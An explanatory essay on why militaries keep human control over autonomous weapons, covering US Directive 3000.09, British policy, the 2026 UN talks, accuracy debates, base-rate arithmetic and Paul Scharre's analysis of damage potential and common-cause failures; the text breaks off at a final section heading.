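# Why militaries keep humans in the loop of autonomous weapons, even if machines err less often

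## What does "human in the loop" mean, and do militaries require it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. To "engage" a target is to use force against it, for instance by firing a gun or flying an explosive drone into it. Governments have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, in their own defence ministries and at the United Nations, and much of the argument is about what role people should have. Military spokesmen often promise that a "human in the loop" will approve or supervise the use of force.

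The promise to keep a human in the loop looks odd if the machine makes fewer mistakes. If a computer mistakes a civilian truck for a military one less often than a tired nineteen-year-old does, making it wait for the nineteen-year-old seems to add delay and errors. Armed forces appear to insist on a human in the loop anyway, but the United States and Britain, at least, have published policies that require something looser.

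### One gun, three kinds of control

One example is a gun that guards an airfield against small drones. A radar and a camera feed a computer, which picks out objects that look like attacking drones, and the gun can aim and fire within a second or two. The operator is a soldier at a nearby console, whose job varies in this example while the hardware stays the same.

A gun with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous. It tracks an object, then waits for the operator to approve firing at it. Each target needs its own approval, so ten drones require ten approvals. If the operator is asleep or the console cable has come loose, the gun doesn't fire.

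With a human on the loop, the gun fires unless the operator stops it. She watches the same screen, but the gun no longer needs her approval to fire, so it keeps firing if she falls asleep.

A human is out of the loop when the gun engages and no person can intervene in time. This can happen because nobody is at the console, but also when an operator has a working stop button, if several drones arrive together and the gun finishes engaging them before she understands the first alarm. The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop therefore depends on how much time the operator has as well as on the weapon's design, and a weapon can move from one to the other during an attack without anyone deciding that it should.

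The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not an operator can override it. It separately defines "operator-supervised" weapons, which must let a person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That requirement concerns what researchers call damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops. If the airfield gun makes one bad identification, the damage potential is one bad engagement with a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop it is as many as the gun carries out before the operator notices.

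"Semi-autonomous" is also a wider category in American usage than the airfield gun suggests. The Department of Defense applies it to any weapon that will engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can qualify, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile sent against "that column on the road" has a human in the loop, even if the person made a single decision before launch that covered a dozen vehicles. A missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

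### Directive 3000.09

Statements about human control differ in how binding they are. A law binds an armed force until a legislature or the parties to a treaty change it, while a policy binds it until the responsible official signs a new one. A public assurance is not binding, though breaking it may embarrass the people who gave it.

Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons but excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. Its stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

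An unintended engagement is force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the airfield gun shoots down a friendly helicopter and kills the crew, this is also fratricide, the mistaken killing of members of one's own or allied forces.

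The usual argument about accuracy considers the probability of errors but not their consequences. An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong across a stated set of situations, such as one wrong shot in a thousand over a summer of trials in clear weather. It does not show how the wrong shots come about or whether they cluster. A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, with its own cause, pattern and consequences. For example, the gun might mistake any slow helicopter flying out of a low sun for a large drone. Brittleness is the tendency of a system that works well in expected conditions to fail badly outside them, as the gun might after a move from a desert airfield to a snowy one. A common-cause failure occurs when one flaw or condition makes many copies of a system fail together. If forty airfields run the same gun on the same software, one bad update can disable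 all forty guns or make them err on the same night.

The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This does not mean making a weapon as safe as possible by never firing it. The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, along with coding errors, jamming and decoys.

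The directive's policy statement contains its best-known phrase, requiring designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The words "human in the loop" do not occur in the document. The design must allow human judgment, but no sentence obliges anyone to exercise it for each shot. The phrase about appropriate levels "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

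People can also exercise judgment before a weapon encounters a target. Before a new autonomous weapon enters development, senior officials must verify that its design leaves room for human judgment in the intended "planning and employment processes". A commander might decide where the airfield gun will stand, when it will run, and what size and speed of object it may fire at. On a natural reading, she has then exercised judgment over the use of force before the first drone appears.

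The directive's closest thing to a human check during an engagement is a rule that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. This safeguard works only when the weapon detects that it has reached a limit. A gun that mistakes a helicopter for a drone with high confidence, inside its permitted area and hours, would detect no such limit and so would not seek the operator's input.

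Much of the remaining text concerns the operator's understanding of the weapon. The Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's state, clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy action. These rules address what psychologists call automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation at hand warrants, which avoids both blind faith and blanket suspicion.

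The directive is strictest about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that the tests were realistic, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it goes wrong, and that lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially.

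Four kinds of weapon escape this senior review, though not the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand, and that fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
3. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
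4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against materiel.

With a human in the loop, the airfield gun needs no senior review, even if its targets are people. With a human on the loop, it is exempt under the second heading if it fires only at drones that are attacking the base. Without a supervisor, the gun must go to the three officials for review. A supervised gun that can fire at intruders by the fence needs their review too, because the exemption covers only equipment as targets. The policy permits either version if the three officials approve it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

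The United States allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop for each shot, but Pentagon policy makes it easier to include one. A programme that leaves the choice of targets to an operator avoids two rounds of approval at the top of the department, which gives its managers a reason to prefer that arrangement whatever its merits in battle.

### Public assurances and the British formula

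Pentagon spokesmen claim more human control than Pentagon policy requires. In June 2026, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported that a revision of American targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. Asked for comment, an official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

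The first statement depends on what counts as critical, which the official did not explain. The second seems to conflict with the directive's exemptions, which describe weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Perhaps the official meant only newer software built on machine learning, not the older automatic defences of ships and bases. Even so, the assurance describes present practice at most, and the directive does not prevent the department from changing that practice after a senior review.

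Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. According to NDTV, the company and the Pentagon fell out over this. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wanted to choose for itself whether to require a human decision. If it had already treated a human decision at each use of force as a fixed rule, it would have had little to quarrel about on that point.

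The British government published a similar policy in 2022. It requires human involvement appropriate to the circumstances in every process of finding, selecting and attacking targets, according to the paraphrase in *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek account of reporting by the Financial Times. British officials have been considering whether to relax the restrictions. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same constraints. He also said that some British missile systems can already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

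Carns insisted that none of this contradicts official policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes the British debate as one about lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets, which would make his remark a clear departure. But if in.gr reports the 2022 formula accurately, his claim is plausible, because the human involvement "appropriate to the circumstances" can be smaller during a missile swarm. A government can therefore reduce human control without rewriting its policy, and still call that policy "human control". Semafor reports that other NATO members are having the same debate.

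### The American rules in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, ninety days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. The deadline passed around September, but no updated text appears to have been made public, and the latest public version is from January 2023. The Pentagon could have changed the rule without publishing the new text. It approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

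The memorandum's main instruction is to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not require a person to approve each use of force. The White House does require that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing without failure "under given conditions", which is roughly what an error rate measures. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and so is the opposite of brittleness. The separate definitions imply that a weapon can be reliable without being robust. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, which does not require approval in advance. Commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI.

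The armed forces are reorganizing in the same direction. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic weapons across the services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the team preparing the command had issued a memo with near-term deadlines by early December. None of this changes the directive, but it increases the number of weapons that may have to meet its requirements.

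Congress has considered turning some of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires a weapon to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

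This amounts to a requirement for a human on the loop, meaning that an operator must be able to supervise and stop the weapon but need not approve each shot. It would still be stricter than the directive, under which the three officials can approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. How much stricter would depend on whether a stop button counts as a way to intervene if no one could press it in time. The senators also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and their bill authorizes a separate combatant command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The committee gave much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

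The committee's text does absolutely prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the Senate, a vote to open debate had failed on 14 July, mainly over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers still had to agree on a common text, so the committee draft's provisions on human supervision were not yet law.

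### The UN talks on conventional weapons

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Diplomats have tried to write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Campaigners in these UN talks want more than the American formula. They ask for "meaningful human control", a debated standard under which a person must have enough knowledge, time and authority to govern the use of force. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target she knows nothing about is in the loop but would not meet this standard.

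The convention's parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the bargaining ran into the early hours of the 21st. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

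The conference did agree on a two-year mandate for a group of government experts, who will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remains possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, in a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee.

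The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under its rules, the supervised airfield gun could probably keep shooting at drones, subject to limits. The same gun would be illegal if it selected and fired at people on its own, whereas the Pentagon would have three officials decide whether to allow it.

Russia's position matters most for the claim that *militaries*, not only Western ones, insist on a human in the loop. Its delegates dragged out the November talks and obstructed tighter limits, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the Guardian's coverage. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* says Russia's motive was to have more freedom to develop the weapons, and that the United States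 wants the same. Both articles describe Russian policy from the outside, and one comes from a country at war with Russia. A country can also oppose a treaty while keeping a person in charge of its own weapons, as American policy shows. Still, neither article is evidence that Russia has accepted a duty to have a person approve each attack.

NATO members were divided in Geneva. Belgium sided with Brazil and Mexico, while the United States and Russia were on the other side. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, yet its forces fly the Saker Scout, a drone that in.gr describes as recognizing and attacking preset categories of military target. If no operator selects the particular vehicle or formation, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

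## In what sense could a machine be more accurate than a soldier?

Well before armies had drones like the Saker Scout, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could one day fight more humanely than soldiers. In a talk that the Naval Postgraduate School reported, he conceded that some systems would fail, but said that a system that made fewer mistakes than a human would be a success.

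### Arkin's case for robots

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man at a window holding something long may have to shoot before he knows what it is, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot has no life to lose, so its commander can order it to wait, or to drive closer and look. It could therefore shoot fewer people by mistake even if it recognized objects no better than the soldier did.

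Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They would feel no fear or anger, and they need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and ignore the rest. He cites the belief that this tendency contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also monitor them and report crimes.

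Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops deployed in Iraq. About 10% of those surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Some 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

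These numbers mostly measure misconduct. A soldier who kills a prisoner to avenge a friend knows who the prisoner is. Part of Arkin's case is therefore that robots would obey the law more reliably, which is different from identifying targets more accurately. This argument depends on lawful orders, because a robot's lack of hatred would not stop it from following an order to attack everyone in a village.

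Some of the advantages come from taking the soldier off the battlefield, so a remote-controlled robot has them too. Its operator can sit in safety, look through the same sensors and wait. Arkin answers that abuses occur even when an operator directly controls a drone, and that distance can numb people to killing. His argument about waiting is weaker for weapons that protect people, such as the airfield gun. If it holds its fire until the target is certain, the soldiers on the airfield bear the risk.

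In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, says critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, especially in combat. Heller thinks it "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law of war better than people do.

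He is right that the comparison should use real soldiers, but it should also use real machines. Heller and Arkin both compare today's soldier with a machine that no one has built yet. Arkin acknowledges this, calling his laboratory's first steps "very preliminary". His list of "daunting problems remaining" includes telling combatants from noncombatants, which is much of what the soldier below the window has to do.

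### The precision argument

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, bases his argument on weapons that already exist. He told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that homing missiles date from the same period. He said people generally think these weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War because they are more effective and more accurate, which tends to make civilian casualties less likely.

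Schneider guessed that a recent strike on a Hezbollah compound, which killed perhaps 50 or 100 people, would have killed tens of thousands if carried out with wartime methods. Horowitz added that such an attack would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about bombs, but it compares guided weapons with unguided ones, and people usually chose the targets for both. Better guidance made the weapons land closer to those targets. That is a good reason to want guided weapons, but it gives much less support to the idea that software would choose targets better than an officer would.

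Horowitz's own test is that a new autonomous weapon should be at least as good as the weapons already in service. He thinks armed forces have strong reasons to apply it, since their own people may die if a weapon is unreliable.

### How often do soldiers get it wrong?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

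This was an unintended engagement by well-trained people with good equipment, though not strictly fratricide, because nobody died. Ramos still concludes that a machine should inform such a decision but never make it. He accepts that software comparing sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But he argues that in close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that telling which requires judgment that more data will not supply.

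His story only partly supports that conclusion, because the human judgment he wants to keep failed on the ridge. But all the information he had supported firing, so a machine given the same intercepts and reports might well have recommended it too. To do better, the machine would have needed something he lacked, perhaps a reliable position for each friendly soldier. The episode is better evidence for giving platoon leaders more information than for either view of who should decide.

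Supporters of military AI tell similar stories to argue the opposite. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson about Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort since 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video and other data. One Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another blamed delays to the project for an American drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Both men were guessing what software would have done in incidents where nobody used it.

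None of this yields an error rate for soldiers. A list of mistaken attacks or a count of fratricides gives only the number of errors. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of decisions, including all the times a soldier watched somebody through a sight and rightly did not fire, and those decisions not to fire leave little trace. Arkin's survey figures don't provide that total, since they measure attitudes and admitted misconduct.

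### Hitting, recognizing and judging

"Accurate" can describe at least three abilities: hitting the point aimed at, recognizing an object (such as labelling a shape in a video as a tank), and judging whether an attack on that object is lawful. Judging lawfulness depends on facts the object's appearance may not reveal, such as whether its crew is surrendering or how many civilians are nearby.

Horowitz's example of a homing missile shows the difference between hitting the right kind of object and attacking lawfully. A pilot fires at what he believes is an enemy radar, and the missile later switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. If that radar is on the roof of a school or hospital, the attack may be unlawful even though the missile recognized and hit the right kind of object.

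A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 reportedly killed 168 people, including schoolchildren. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) recounts press reports that American investigators believe US forces were responsible. A preliminary Pentagon review attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error about the location. If the review is right, more accurate weapon guidance would not have prevented the deaths. It is unclear whether Maven nominated the school, which had probably been on American target lists for years.

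Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* summarizes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software selected the exact object to attack, most likely some propane tanks. The drone missed them, exploded nearby and killed three civilians. The software may still have recognized the tanks correctly. Whether anyone could lawfully attack them is a separate question, and the answer would depend partly on who was using the fuel.

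Sometimes a commander removes most of the recognition problem by declaring everything in an area a target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". Under such a rule the software can hardly pick a wrong target, because anyone it finds counts as a target. The accuracy of the attack then depends on whether the person who chose the field knew that no medic or villager was in it.

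In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says American planners have made a similar argument to her about the sea. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of ocean, the planners would treat whatever remains as hostile, so an algorithm that merely detects that something is there might be good enough. They would accept much less error in a city. Whether the same software is acceptable therefore depends on what else is in the area.

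### A machine that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a machine watches a valley containing 1,000 people and vehicles, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 hostile ones and miss 0.5. It will also flag 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. That makes 10.4 errors in 1,000 decisions, so the machine is right about 99% of the time. But if it fired at everything it flagged, 9.9 of its 19.4 targets, slightly more than half, would be harmless.

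The 99% accuracy comes mostly from leaving harmless things alone, which is easy when nearly everything is harmless. A broken machine that never raised an alarm would make only 10 errors and score a little higher.

Let *p* be the share of objects that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile objects that the machine flags, and *f* the share of harmless objects that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce more false alarms than true ones.

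If the same machine is used on a front line where 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, it raises 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are false. It also misses 25 hostile objects, for 30 errors in all. Its overall accuracy falls to 97%, even though its software is unchanged and its alarms are far more reliable than before.

A soldier can be better than this machine in one place and worse in the other. A more cautious but less observant soldier might detect 70% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones. These figures, like the machine's, are invented.

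| Hostile objects in 1,000 | Machine's errors | Soldier's errors | Share of machine's alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | about 8 | 51% |
| 500 | 30 | 152.5 | 1% |

The soldier is more accurate in the valley, and the machine is much more accurate at the front. They are equally accurate when about 20 of the 1,000 objects are hostile. Anyone who claims that the machine is "more accurate on average" therefore needs to say where the average was measured, because accuracy at the front is a poor guide to accuracy in the valley. The totals also count a missed gunman and a dead farmer as one error each, though few commanders would weigh them equally. The example also favors the machine by assuming that it sees equally well in both places, when snow or smoke could change its detection rate.

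The Patriot missile batteries that the US Army sent to the 2003 invasion of Iraq faced a far more lopsided mix than the valley's. The Army expected heavy missile attacks, but Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real attacks. No single battery watched all those flights, and the one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, but a very low error rate would still have left most alarms false.

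### Tests of people against machines

Project Maven provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between soldiers and software. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60%, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by the news distributor Nordot. In snow, the software's score dropped to 30%. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives the same two scores for the software and adds that the 60% was for good weather.

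The soldiers scored higher, but these figures are weak evidence. The percentages do not show how many images the test used, how long the soldiers had to look, or how many lorries either side mistook for tanks. The soldiers' score in snow is also missing, and people presumably find white tanks harder to spot on white ground too. The figures are about two years old and measure software working alone, whereas Maven's users are supposed to check what it finds.

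Two reports of Maven's early performance seem to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, says that about a week into combat trials the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80% accuracy. Kraus, following Manson's book, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. As the valley example shows, software can find most of the objects it is meant to find and still raise mostly false alarms.

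That would fit Manson's account in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The first algorithms, which Maven's team took to Somalia, examined each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off. They also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm found somebody hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Whether someone thought the machine better or worse than people would depend on which of these episodes they knew about.

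Software that has to run on the weapon has done worse. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. She also said the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

Newer public head-to-head tests, from 2025 or 2026, are hard to find, as are public comparisons of error rates from actual battlefields. The armed forces may have such results in classified files, but they publicize speed and savings in staff. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. It also says the system can speed up decisions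 "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate for either cell.

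## Why can a weapon that errs less often be more dangerous?

Even if a fair test showed that a weapon erred less often than the soldiers it would replace, the test would not show how much harm the weapon could do once it started to err. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre argues that armed forces should weigh that harm as well as the chance of a mistake. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the first version of Directive 3000.09. He assumes that an autonomous weapon would do its job lawfully in most conditions and allows that it might fail less often than a weapon under human control. But he still concludes that it carries a "qualitatively different degree of risk" from the same weapon with a human in the loop.

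### What determines the damage

Like the directive, Scharre considers both the probability and the consequences of a failure. The consequences depend on how much damage the weapon can do, which can be large even when the error rate is tiny.

Damage potential depends first on what Scharre calls inherent hazard, the harm that can result from doing the task wrong. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on the setting, just as a self-driving car is more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track.

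The time between a failure and its correction depends mostly on the kind of human control. Scharre claims that an operator in the loop can stop a mistake from being repeated, though she may well approve the first one. An operator on the loop first has to understand what is going wrong, which can take a long time with a complicated machine. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

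The damage a weapon does before someone corrects it also depends on how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre adds the number of identical weapons operating at once, because they could all fail from the same cause.

He gives no formula, but his variables fit together roughly like this. Suppose a failing weapon makes *r* engagements a minute and somebody needs *t* minutes to stop it. It has ammunition for *m* engagements, and within its reach are *g* objects that the flaw would lead it to attack. It can then make at most *rt*, *m* or *g* unintended engagements, whichever is smallest. If each one does harm *h*, and *n* identical weapons fail together, the damage potential is

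*D* = *n* × *h* × min(*rt*, *m*, *g*)

If the airfield gun engages six targets a minute, and its operator takes thirty seconds to realize that the gun is shooting at friendly helicopters, it can shoot down three. Forty airfields with the same fault on the same night could lose 120. If every gun had waited for approval before each shot, and every operator had wrongly approved the first and refused the second, the airfields would have lost 40. None of these figures depends on how often the guns err.

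### Four weapons with the same flaw

Scharre illustrates these variables with four weapons that destroy radars. He supposes that all four have the same sensor and targeting software, and that the same fault makes the software mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. A crew fires it at a particular known or suspected radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. A faulty HARM can hit the wrong object only if one lies within the seeker's narrow view during the short time the seeker is on. If that happens, the crew can stop firing HARMs.

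The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and dives into a radar when it finds one. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, so a fault could lead it to a wrong target over a much longer time and a larger area than the same fault could in a weapon that flies only briefly. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, and its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

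Scharre's other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and return to base. One sends data on each target, perhaps with an image, to a human controller and waits for approval. If a missile goes astray, the controller can halt the rest. The other drone attacks without approval. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles, and a fault could keep it attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

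All four weapons would get the same score in a test of target recognition, because they use the same software. But they differ in how much harm a failure does and in what their operators can know beforehand. A crew that fires a HARM can consider whether that particular radar stands among houses, while someone who launches a Harpy has to judge the whole area.

### A hundred weapons and one bad day

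Scharre, too, warns that a tiny error rate can produce many errors if a weapon has enough chances to make them. If the chance of fratricide is 1 in 10,000 per encounter, a million encounters with friendly forces would lead to about 100 fratricides. The same calculation applies to soldiers, so by itself it doesn't favour either humans or machines.

His stronger point is that copies of one program can easily all make the same mistake at the same time. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, because even two officers in the same situation may reach different conclusions.

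In an invented example, an army has 100 weapons, and each makes one engagement a day. With human crews, each engagement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, so the crews average 2 errors a day. The chance of exactly *k* errors in a day is C(100, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* crews out of 100. Summing this from *k* = 10 to 100 gives about 0.000034, so the crews make ten or more errors on about one day in 29,000, or about once every 80 years on average.

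The army then replaces the crews with 100 machines. On 199 days out of 200, each machine errs independently about 0.5% of the time, so the fleet averages half an error a day. On the remaining day, a shared flaw makes all 100 fail. Over 200 days the machines make about 200 errors, or about one a day, while the crews would make 400, but half of the machines' errors happen on a single day.

The machines would do better than the crews on average only if the flaw appeared less often than about one day in 66. Nobody would know in advance how often it would appear, since a trial lasting a few months could easily miss the bad day.

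Fleets of unarmed or lightly tested machines have already failed together. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and went idle. Navy personnel spent the night towing them to shore, according to a critical blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* That August, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed Navy vessels drifting off California for almost an hour, Jeans reported for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Because the boats stopped and did not attack anything, these incidents are good evidence that one fault can disable a whole fleet, but much weaker evidence that one would make a fleet fire on its own side.

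### When the bad day should decide

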